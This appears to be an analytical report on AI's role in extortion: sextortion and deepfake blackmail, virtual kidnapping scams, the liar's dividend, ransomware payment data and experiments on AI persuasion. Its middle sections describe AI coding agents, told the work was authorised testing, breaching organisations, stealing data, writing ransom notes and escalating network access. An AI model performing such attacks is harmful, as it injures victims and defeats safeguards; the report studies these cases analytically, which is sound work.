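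Many sextortion losses are smaller than that. The roughly 64,000 people who gave the FBI their age when they reported sextortion in 2025 lost $44 million, an average of about $690 each. The average was about $115 for those under 20 and $2,400 for those over 60. These averages include people who paid nothing, so those who did pay lost more, but the figures suggest that an extortionist can often make money without a fake that would convince the public.

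In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 84% of the young people surveyed said that deepfake nudes hurt the person depicted, mostly through emotional distress and damage to reputation. The survey measured opinions about harm rather than actual harm, but these opinions are still relevant to blackmail because a victim's decision to pay depends on the harm they expect.

Fear can also distort the victim's estimate of b. Extortionists often threaten to send images to family, friends or classmates, according to Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025*. Those people know the victim well and may be the most willing to believe that an image is fake, but the victim cannot find out without telling them. A victim who tells nobody has only the extortionist's account of what will happen. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 American minors, found that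 one in five of those who had experienced a sexual interaction online told nobody, and that fear of shame and judgement had grown as a reason for silence.

That account is usually misleading. NCMEC warns that cooperating or paying rarely stops the blackmail. If so, s is close to r, and paying makes little sense. A promise to delete a fake is also worth less than a promise to delete a stolen file, because anyone with the same ordinary photograph can make another fake.

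Among the young victims in Thorn's survey, 39% said the extortionist had wanted more sexual images and 22% said the extortionist had wanted money. Sending more images gives the extortionist more leverage, so complying is much more harmful than it may seem to a frightened child.

### Fake kidnappings and cloned voices

Criminals also use fakes to convince families that a relative is in danger. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes scammers who claim to have kidnapped someone, threaten violence, and send an altered photo or video as proof. This is coercion by threat of violence rather than blackmail, and it works only if the family believes the kidnapping might have happened.

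A family may have reason to pay a ransom even if they think the kidnapping is probably fake. Suppose a mother would give up to $1 million to save her son, and thinks that paying real kidnappers would cut the chance of his death by 50 percentage points. If she thinks there is only a 2% chance that the kidnapping is real, it is still reasonable for her to pay up to $10,000. The fake photograph only has to seem possibly real to her until she pays, whether or not the public believes it.

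Such threats stop working as soon as the family reaches the supposed hostage, which is why scammers press them to act immediately. The altered photographs often contain errors, such as missing tattoos or wrong body proportions, and the FBI says scammers sometimes send them in messages that disappear before anyone can look closely. The FBI advises families to agree on a code word in advance and to try to contact the person before considering any payment.

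Recorded losses are small so far. The FBI attributes more than $5 million in 2025 losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. That is about one dollar in every 4,000 that Americans reported losing to internet crime. For 2024, the news item *Crims using social media images in virtual kidnapping scams* cites FBI figures of 357 "emergency scam" complaints and $2.7 million in losses, or about $7,600 per complaint. The two labels may cover different cases, so the apparent near-doubling of losses may not be real.

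AI's role in these losses is also uncertain. Fraudsters were impersonating grandchildren by phone long before voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent has no way to tell a cloned voice from a person imitating the grandchild on a bad line. The FBI's kidnapping warning mentions altered photographs but does not specify whether AI was used to alter them, and it gives no number of cases. Criminals also use voice cloning to impersonate company executives and officials.

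### If anyone can call a recording fake

Fakes could also weaken blackmail. Once people know how easily computers can forge recordings, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. It lowers b for both real and fabricated evidence, which reduces what a blackmailer can demand for either.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain from such denials. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using four real political scandals. Most participants read about a scandal, but some in two of the experiments watched a video of it. The researchers randomly varied the politician's response. In some versions the politician falsely blamed misinformation, either by suggesting there was too much of it for anyone to be sure what was true or by accusing opponents of inventing the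 story. In others the politician apologised or said nothing.

Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when used against written reports, and raised it more than an apology or silence did. EGAP's research brief on the experiments, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, notes that the denials worked even on voters from the other party. The denials were largely ineffective against video. In a further experiment, a fact-check could remove the politician's gain.

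Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) interpret the video results as inconclusive rather than negative. Casting general doubt on information brought no more support than silence did, but there were some signs that blaming opponents worked. The video experiments did not test an apology, so they cannot show whether a denial would have worked better. They also date from 2023 or earlier, and people who have since seen many convincing AI videos may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.

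These results suggest that written evidence gives a blackmailer less leverage than it seems to. An official whose stolen emails show a bribe might deny everything and keep most of his supporters. But supporters want to believe him, whereas a suspicious spouse or employer may ask questions and check the answers. He also knows the emails are real, so he must worry that the blackmailer holds more evidence, or that a bank or a colleague could confirm them. The experiments measured public support after a scandal, so they do not show whether the option to deny would lead anyone to refuse to pay.

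The liar's dividend also protects people unequally. Suppose a damaging document would do $10,000 of harm if people believed it and none if they did not. With the same 40-point difference between r and s, a fall in b from 90% to 10% cuts the most a victim would pay by 89%, from $3,600 to $400. For the sexual image in the earlier example, the same fall cuts it by only 57%, because much of the harm occurs whether or not people believe the image is real. Widespread fakes may therefore protect a corrupt official threatened with a document more than a teenager threatened with a sexual image.

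### Can people or software tell?

How far b falls depends partly on how easily people can recognise a fake. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), IWF investigators have growing difficulty telling AI-made abuse imagery from real photographs. They label material as AI-made if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is false. A fake without visible mistakes may therefore pass as real unless the person depicted comes forward. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the foundation identified 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025, a 14% increase, but some fakes may have passed as real, so this is probably an undercount. The FBI also considers AI-made content increasingly difficult to detect. These assessments of difficulty are the judgements of people who handle such material, not measured error rates, and they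 come mostly from work on images rather than voices.

People who know the person depicted can more easily spot a fake. A parent, for example, may notice a missing tattoo that a stranger would not. This helps in a kidnapping scam if the parent is calm enough to look. It helps less in blackmail, where the victim already knows the image is false and needs to convince others.

Software that finds copies of known abuse images works equally well on real and fabricated ones. NCMEC turns known images into digital fingerprints called hashes, which participating companies use to find copies. By the end of 2025 it had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Young people can also submit hashes of their own images through a service called Take It Down, which received more than 130,000 submissions that year. However, the matching can't recognise a new fake until someone has reported it.

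Software that judges whether an image is real can mistake genuine images for fakes and fakes for genuine images. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine images, and one image in ten is fake, half of the images it flags will be genuine. A guilty official could therefore cite a false alarm to support a denial. The detector would also pass one fake in ten as real, which could leave an innocent victim worse off than if nobody had run the test. Even a correct result may come after the people whose reaction the victim feared have seen the image, and it cannot undo the humiliation.

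## What have criminals done with AI extortion so far?

Extortion with fabricated images usually targets one person. Criminals who extort organisations mostly rely on real files, and since 2025 some have used AI agents to steal the files, read them and decide what to demand.

### One operator, seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an operation, GTG-2002, in which one criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish the data the agent had copied, but did not encrypt the victims' files as in a typical ransomware attack.

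Claude Code worked on every stage of the attacks. The operator's standing instructions described them as authorised security testing. Claude Code looked for weakly protected networks, gathered passwords and copied out data, and Anthropic found that it also helped decide how to get into networks and which data to take. It then sorted the stolen files, which included bank details, patient records and restricted defence documents, and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that quoted exact financial figures and staff numbers and included threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

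The agent also wrote what it called profit plans, which compared several ways of making money from the same files. The operator could threaten the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or threaten people whose details were in it. In one example, the last option involved approaching the organisation's major donors one by one. This resembles the Enron test, which involved searching a company's files for leverage over individuals, but Anthropic did not report that the operator ever threatened any donors. Anthropic published simulated versions of the plans and notes, which illustrate the method but do not show exactly what any victim received.

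Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. It could see what the operator asked Claude to do, but any Bitcoin payment would have happened elsewhere. It also did not report how many hours the operator spent or estimate what the same person could have done without AI, so we cannot use this case to measure how much AI helped. The demands were modest compared with those in the Dutch ransomware cases that Meurs and colleagues studied, where gangs with stolen data first demanded an average of nearly €3 million.

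With sums this large, extortionists are limited more by skilled people's time than by their wages, because an experienced intruder can work on only a few networks at once. Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. If so, AI mainly increases the number of organisations one person can attack and the number of people able to attempt such attacks.

### A professional script from an unskilled extortionist

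Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* reports a case described in February 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An extortionist filmed a threat from bed while visibly drunk, reading an AI-written script word for word from a screen. The script had deadlines and pressure tactics like those of a professional gang. Unit 42 concluded that AI had made the attacker look professional enough to be dangerous, but no smarter.

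It is unclear how dangerous this is, because a well-written threat doesn't give the sender any leverage. It may frighten a victim who takes fluent writing as a sign of competence, but fluency becomes a weaker sign as more people use AI. Suppose one extortion note in five comes from someone who really has stolen data, and nine in ten of those notes are well written. If only one bluffer in ten can write well, a well-written note is genuine 69% of the time. If nine bluffers in ten can, that falls to 20%. The victim then has more reason to ask for proof, such as a sample of the files, which the man in bed may not have had.

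### Agents inside ransomware gangs

Established gangs have given agents more demanding work. In August 2026 the security company Sophos recovered records from an AI coding assistant used by the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the criminals gave agents stolen logins and a target, and that the agents explored the network, looked for passwords and extended their access with little supervision. The agents gained administrator access to some victims' networks, and the group later named three of those victims on the site where it publishes stolen data. People still carried out the initial break-ins and released the ransomware.

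Like the GTG-2002 operator, the group told the models that the work was authorised testing. It at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively and later added others, including some from xAI and Moonshot. Two more security firms published analyses of Aur0ra, but both seem to have used the same exposed folder of files, so they may not be independent confirmation.

The evidence is more indirect for a September 2026 attack on a group of British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, inferred AI's role largely from the timing. The attacker retried nine times, each time 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the new attempt changed a single detail or was a complete rewrite. A person would probably have needed longer for a complete rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person chose the tasks and a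 model dealt with the errors. Baciu's employer, the security company Bitdefender, had no access to the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying text back and forth.

In both cases the documented AI work falls mostly between the break-in and the demand. There are also signs that gangs use AI at the next step, to decide what their stolen data is worth. In September 2026 the French technology outlet LeMagIT reported in *Ransomware & IA* that extortionists were now using AI to get value from stolen data as well as to run attacks. A year earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to analyse records from password-stealing software and build profiles of the victims. Nobody has shown how much extra money this kind of analysis brings in.

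### The surge of autumn 2026

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no new capability from the AI agents' tools. The NCSC's broader assessment, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

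The change seems to have been quick. Three weeks before the November warning, the NCSC's head predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was then helping to uncover far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI. The attack stages listed run from scouting a network to copying out its data, and do not include extortion, which would come next. The FBI did not identify the attackers, as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new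 warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Some may be spies who will never ask for money.

Reuters tried to measure the surge by asking 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October, and Claims Journal carried the findings in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Many firms said breaches had risen by 30% to 100%. Cisco handled more than twice its 2026 monthly average, and the Israeli company Sygnia recorded three times as many attacks as a year earlier. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over October 2025, and Rapid7 had 41% more incidents while severe ones stayed level. The firms counted different things against different baselines, and most of them sell protection against the attacks they described. Their figures also include thefts and break-ins with no ransom demand.

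Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an American company that had agreed to pay a ransomware gang. When it tried to send the money, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is only one executive's account, but it is consistent with AI speeding up break-ins while people still do the bargaining and collecting.

### What "linked to AI" means

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported an estimate from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by a security company. According to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (2026), the respondents were 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

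Semperis's count of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way" covers two different things. In its survey, 40% of respondents said they had suffered an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited their own organisation's AI agents or systems. These figures add up to exactly the headline 84%, so that number probably combines them. If so, the victim's AI was a way in or a target in more than half of the "linked" cases, and the attacker may not have used AI to plan the attack or write the threat.

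The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. The CBS article's opening sentence refers to 84% of surveyed victims, and 69% of Semperis's respondents had been attacked more than once in the previous year. An organisation attacked three times, once with AI, would count as linked to AI even though the other two attacks were not.

Victims are also poorly placed to know whether attackers used AI. Bitdefender had to time individual commands to infer that AI was involved in the 3AM attack, and few IT departments will have done the same. Similar doubts apply to Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), in which 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. They might have meant that AI helped a fraudulent email fool more of their staff, rather than that it made the eventual threat harder to refuse.

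### Does AI make victims pay?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack to estimate which parts of an attack AI improves. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI got better at standard hacking tests, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

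In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. None of the four quantities consistently accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that AI leads to both more attacks and better ones. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

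The models also divide each attack into stages, and AI helped most with getting in, running malicious software, and a final stage called "impact". Impact includes encrypting or destroying files as well as extorting money, so the category is too broad to show whether AI makes victims pay.

There is a good argument that AI should make little difference to whether victims pay. An organisation that can restore its files from backups has less need for the attacker's key. Its insurer may or may not cover a ransom, and its own policy or the law may forbid paying one. A better-written ransom note doesn't change any of these factors. If the argument is right, payment rates should have stayed flat or fallen as criminals adopted AI.

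Ransomware payment rates have mostly fallen. The figures in the table come from Semperis, Proofpoint and two other sources. Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims respond, publishes quarterly payment rates, and TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports the rates for the third quarter of 2025. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been attacked, and SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) compares the results with those of earlier years.

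| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, in TechRadar | All victims, third quarter of 2025 | 23%, a record low |
| Coveware, in TechRadar | Victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, same quarter | 19% |
| Sophos, in SecureWorld | Organisations whose data was encrypted | 56% in 2024, 49% in 2025, 48% in 2026 |
| Semperis | Organisations with at least one successful attack | 78% in 2024, 69% in 2025, 59% in 2026 |
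| Proofpoint | Organisations hit by ransomware, 2026 report | 54% |

The payment rates differ because the sources count different victims. Semperis's figure is probably higher than the rate for a single attack, since most of its respondents had suffered several attacks. If every organisation faced two attacks and had a 36% chance of paying each time, 59% would pay at least once. The trends are easier to compare, and none of the three series with a visible trend is rising.

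Victims were least likely to pay in attacks like GTG-2002, which involved theft without encryption. At Coveware's 19% payment rate, about three of the 17 organisations would have paid, for a total of roughly $225,000 if each paid the lowest demand. That is a guess based on other victims, and some of the 17 may never have received a demand.

Stolen data used to give criminals more leverage. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such mass campaign, which a gang called CL0P ran in 2021. Many victims then had little confidence that they could work out what the gang had taken, and regulators were still adapting their rules on disclosing breaches. AI could weaken this leverage further, because a victim can use a language model to read its own copies of the files and judge how damaging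 they are.

Other recent evidence suggests that the information attackers hold matters more than how they word the threat. Coveware found that the average payment rose 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the gap to a few very large payments, many of them to a group called Silent Ransom, which stole confidential records from prominent law firms. The group got in by deceiving people rather than through automated technical attacks. Law firms have unusually strong reasons to keep their clients' secrets, so a threat of exposure would be powerful whether a person or an AI wrote it.

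Gangs also use older methods to pressure victims. In the Semperis survey, 57% of respondents reported threatening texts, letters or packages, and 37% of attacks involved threats to employees' families or friends. Some organisations paid to protect customers' information or their own reputation, and others paid because they could not get the attackers out of their systems.

AI could still make victims more likely to pay by helping gangs find and destroy their backups, which are one of the best reasons not to pay. One of Aur0ra's operators told an agent to find the victim's backup servers. There is little sign of this in the overall figures so far. Sophos found that 66% of victims with encrypted data restored it from backups in 2026, up from 54% the year before but slightly below the 68% of 2024.

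Payment rates have fallen, but they might have fallen faster without AI, so the drop doesn't rule out an effect. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that Coveware credits police, security staff and lawyers for the drop, and that large companies increasingly refuse to pay. A fair test would compare victims of AI-written and ordinary threats who were similar in size, backups and the sensitivity of the stolen data. There is no good evidence yet that AI makes victims more likely to pay.

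### More threats, or more effective ones?

AI can still increase what extortionists earn without making any threat more effective. Their total income is

total = N × p × R

where N is the number of organisations they threaten, p is the share who pay, and R is the average payment. In the Semperis survey, p fell from 69% to 59% in a year. Gangs would have to threaten only 17% more organisations to receive as many payments as before. If they threatened 50% more, a figure within the range that many firms gave Reuters for the rise in breaches, they would receive 28% more payments despite the lower rate.

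That calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many of October's extra break-ins led to ransom demands. Semperis's findings were in the news by mid-October and Coveware's latest payment figures stop in June, so neither can show how victims of the autumn surge responded. But the calculation shows how payments could rise even as more victims refuse, and IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* describes such a rise in payments. There are also more gangs. The security consultancy S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

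A larger N could also change p indirectly. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira, a gang that attacks many medium-sized companies and asks for relatively little, gets paid more often than average, and contrasts this approach with expensive attacks on large enterprises. If AI makes the Akira approach cheaper and more gangs adopt it, the average payment rate could rise even if no individual company becomes more likely to pay.

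The shortage of experienced advisers may also lead companies to pay more than they need to, or to pay for files they could have restored. On a single day in October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, and bargaining cut demands substantially in the Dutch cases. Companies that pay also risk a second demand. In Proofpoint's survey, 37% of the organisations that paid faced another one, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Houba and colleagues that repeat extortion did not seem common.

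## How persuasive is AI in a single conversation?

Experiments can isolate the effect of an AI's words on people's minds, whereas ransom payments also depend on backups, insurers and the law. Most of these experiments, however, concern political opinions rather than threats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

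### AI against expert persuaders

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

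The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept the 87 best. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the proposals and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 previous conversations. The top performer in each group could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

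| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

AI therefore moved the average rating by about 13 points. Everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot could produce the same average, so it doesn't show what percentage of people changed their minds. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the human group. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than AI's average.

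Earlier evidence was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Better models may explain the change, but so may the instructions they were given. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told their models to argue with facts and evidence, which previous work had found to be the most effective approach.

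In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. But £1 is a small sum, and the participants had only just received it.

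All of these conversations took place in text, between strangers. The researchers stopped everyone from pasting in prepared passages, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages but may have slowed the human persuaders. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, and an experienced fraudster on the telephone might be more persuasive than any of these groups were in text.

### Why did AI do better?

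AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a typical conversation, AI made about 37 checkable factual claims.

To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to human speed and told them to write replies of human length. The slowed AI's claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. It was compared with 43 of the debaters, who had returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied. Coaching had improved the debaters by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and AI at full speed still beat them by 4.1 points.

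The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. A manipulator who doesn't care about the truth therefore seems to lose little persuasiveness by getting things wrong, at least within 15 minutes.

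The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims (54%) per conversation, which implies that debaters went from about three claims to fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Slowing the AI also changed several things at once. Short messages with long gaps between them give readers more time to think of objections, so part of AI's advantage may come from leaving them too little time to do so.

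### What makes a model more persuasive?

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had linked claims with persuasion. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. It varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they had about each person.

A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the 25 additional claims that AI made at full speed in the 2026 experiments should have added 7.5 points, but they added 4.2. The two studies used different models, but the gap suggests that each extra claim adds less as the number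 of claims grows.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made models up to 51% more persuasive with methods applied after ordinary training. Model size mattered less. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but had different later-stage training, differed by 3.5 points. The most effective combination of model, training, instructions and personal information had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed.

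Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded.

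The result about small models may be the most useful to aggressive actors. The researchers had a small version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A GPT-4o model that they had trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion then picked the reply most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. The same method added an average of only 0.6 points to commercial models, which were already more persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. However, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct training did make a small open model more persuasive, by 0.3 standard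 deviations in an experiment with 835 people. But GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in that experiment, which is hard to reconcile with most other studies, so the size of the gain may not hold elsewhere.

A company can monitor how people use its commercial models and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy running on somebody else's computer. The model that picked Llama's replies was commercial, so an attacker who wanted to avoid all oversight would have to train an open model to do the same job. Good training data may be harder to get than the model, and the UK AI Security Institute does not release most transcripts of its persuasion experiments, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. But Dalmiere and colleagues managed without those transcripts, so withholding them can slow such work but not prevent it.

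### Which models persuade best?

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people recruited online. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The researchers measured how many more people took the model's side afterwards than in a control group. This measure gives larger numbers than an average rating, because someone whose view moves slightly can still count as a new supporter.

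On the immigration question, the models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The models may have been more persuasive partly because participants spent more time with them. The video lasted a minute at most, while the models typically wrote more than 600 words in reply to each participant.

The second experiment tested newer models, which argued against the participant's existing view. The models received either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use facts and evidence, the instruction that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found most effective.

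| Model | Both instructions combined | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Anthropic's Claude came first in both experiments and xAI's Grok came last or close to it, though the margins of error are wide enough that neighbouring models could swap ranks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently the most persuasive of the six models they used. However, the ranking depends on the instructions. GPT-5 with a plain instruction did as well as Claude with the facts-and-evidence instruction, and GPT-5's effect almost halved when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. An attacker could therefore gain more by trying a few instructions than by picking the top-ranked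 model.

These results also suggest that persuasion doesn't always depend on facts. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the style of 4,790 conversations, and those with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a politician, had the strongest link with persuasion, but a chatbot may be more likely to make them to someone who already agrees with it. The rating for sources and numbers also doesn't measure how many claims a model makes, since a model can make dozens without citing anything. The 2026 contest with experts can't show whether facts are what persuades people, because its opinion experiments gave every model the facts-and-evidence instruction.

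The models hardly ever refused to take part. In the first experiment they argued the assigned side every time, and in the second the researchers mention only one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead. The task was ordinary, legal political argument, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a request to deceive or threaten someone.

### Does it help to know the target?

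Researchers disagree about whether personalised arguments work much better than generic ones. If they do, stolen mail and old forum posts would be valuable to a manipulator even when they contain no secrets.

Some experiments have found that personalised messages are more persuasive. Across studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile influenced people more than unmatched ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported a similar advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality.

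*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who had no such details, GPT-4 with the details raised the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent by 81%. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could be due to chance.

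That comparison mixes the benefit of personal details with the benefit of using GPT-4. The original article also compared GPT-4 with and without the details, and reported a statistically significant advantage with them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*). The corrected p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The details raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to show whether personalisation helped a lot or not at all.

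Larger experiments have found little benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts, found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that every kind of GPT-4 message they tried produced a shift of about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring the message nor turning it into a conversation clearly increased the shift.

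Argyle and colleagues' result about conversation seems to conflict with that of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who found that a conversation moved opinion by about 3 to 3.6 points more than a single written message. But the written messages in the Hackenburg study also had a larger effect, of 6 to 7 points. Argyle and colleagues' study could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. If conversation increased a 3-point effect by half, the study would probably have missed the 1.5-point gain.

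Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. Their sample was large enough to measure a benefit that small. They tried three ways of using personal information, and none added more than a point.

Defenders of personalisation reply that such studies tailor messages to the wrong things. Teeny and Matz argue, as summarised in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender should not help if that person gives little weight to that trait, whereas tailoring to personality or moral values might work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their result was not conclusive and said they expected future experiments to find an advantage for personalisation. The later study with Tappin partly answers the objection because it also gave its models participants'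 own explanations of their views, but it did not test personality.

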